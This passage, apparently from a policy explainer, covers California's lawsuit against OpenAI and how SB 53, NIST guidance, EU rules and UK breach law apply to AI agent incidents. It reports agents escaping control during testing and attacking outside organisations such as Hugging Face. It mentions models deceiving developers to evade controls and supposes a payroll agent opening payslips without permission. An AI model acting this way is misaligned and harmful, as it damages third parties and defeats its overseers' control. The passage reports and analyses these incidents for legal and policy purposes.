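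Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the suit alleges unfair business practices, deception of the public and a public nuisance. It also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations. It said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found.

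California is asking for $2,500 per violation and repayment of victims' losses. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000, though a court could count violations differently. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company.

Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. After so many public incidents in 2026, other operators will find it harder to say that they could not have expected an agent to leave its scope. But OpenAI both developed the models and ran the test, so its cases may not show how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and a separate operator.

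### Official guidance and reporting duties

Official guidance covers AI agents in general much better than offensive agents. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its standard security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing agents. This work may eventually give operators a common checklist, but private companies generally don't have to follow NIST's guidance.

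The guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is also advice, not law. Financial firms face firmer rules. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires tests of live systems and makes banks report major computer incidents to their regulator. Out-Law notes that EU financial regulators have called on firms to quickly improve how they prevent, detect and manage cyber risks from advanced AI.

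California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the companies that train the largest AI models. Renting a model for a penetration test doesn't by itself bring a firm under the law. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project, a watchdog, has alleged that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

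California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) explains in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the attack a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

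An operator that only rents a model still has to follow ordinary data protection and security laws. Under British data protection law, for example, an organization must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The law makes no exception for a breach that the organization's own test caused. If the payroll agent opened real employees' payslips without permission during a penetration test, the firm might have to report the breach.
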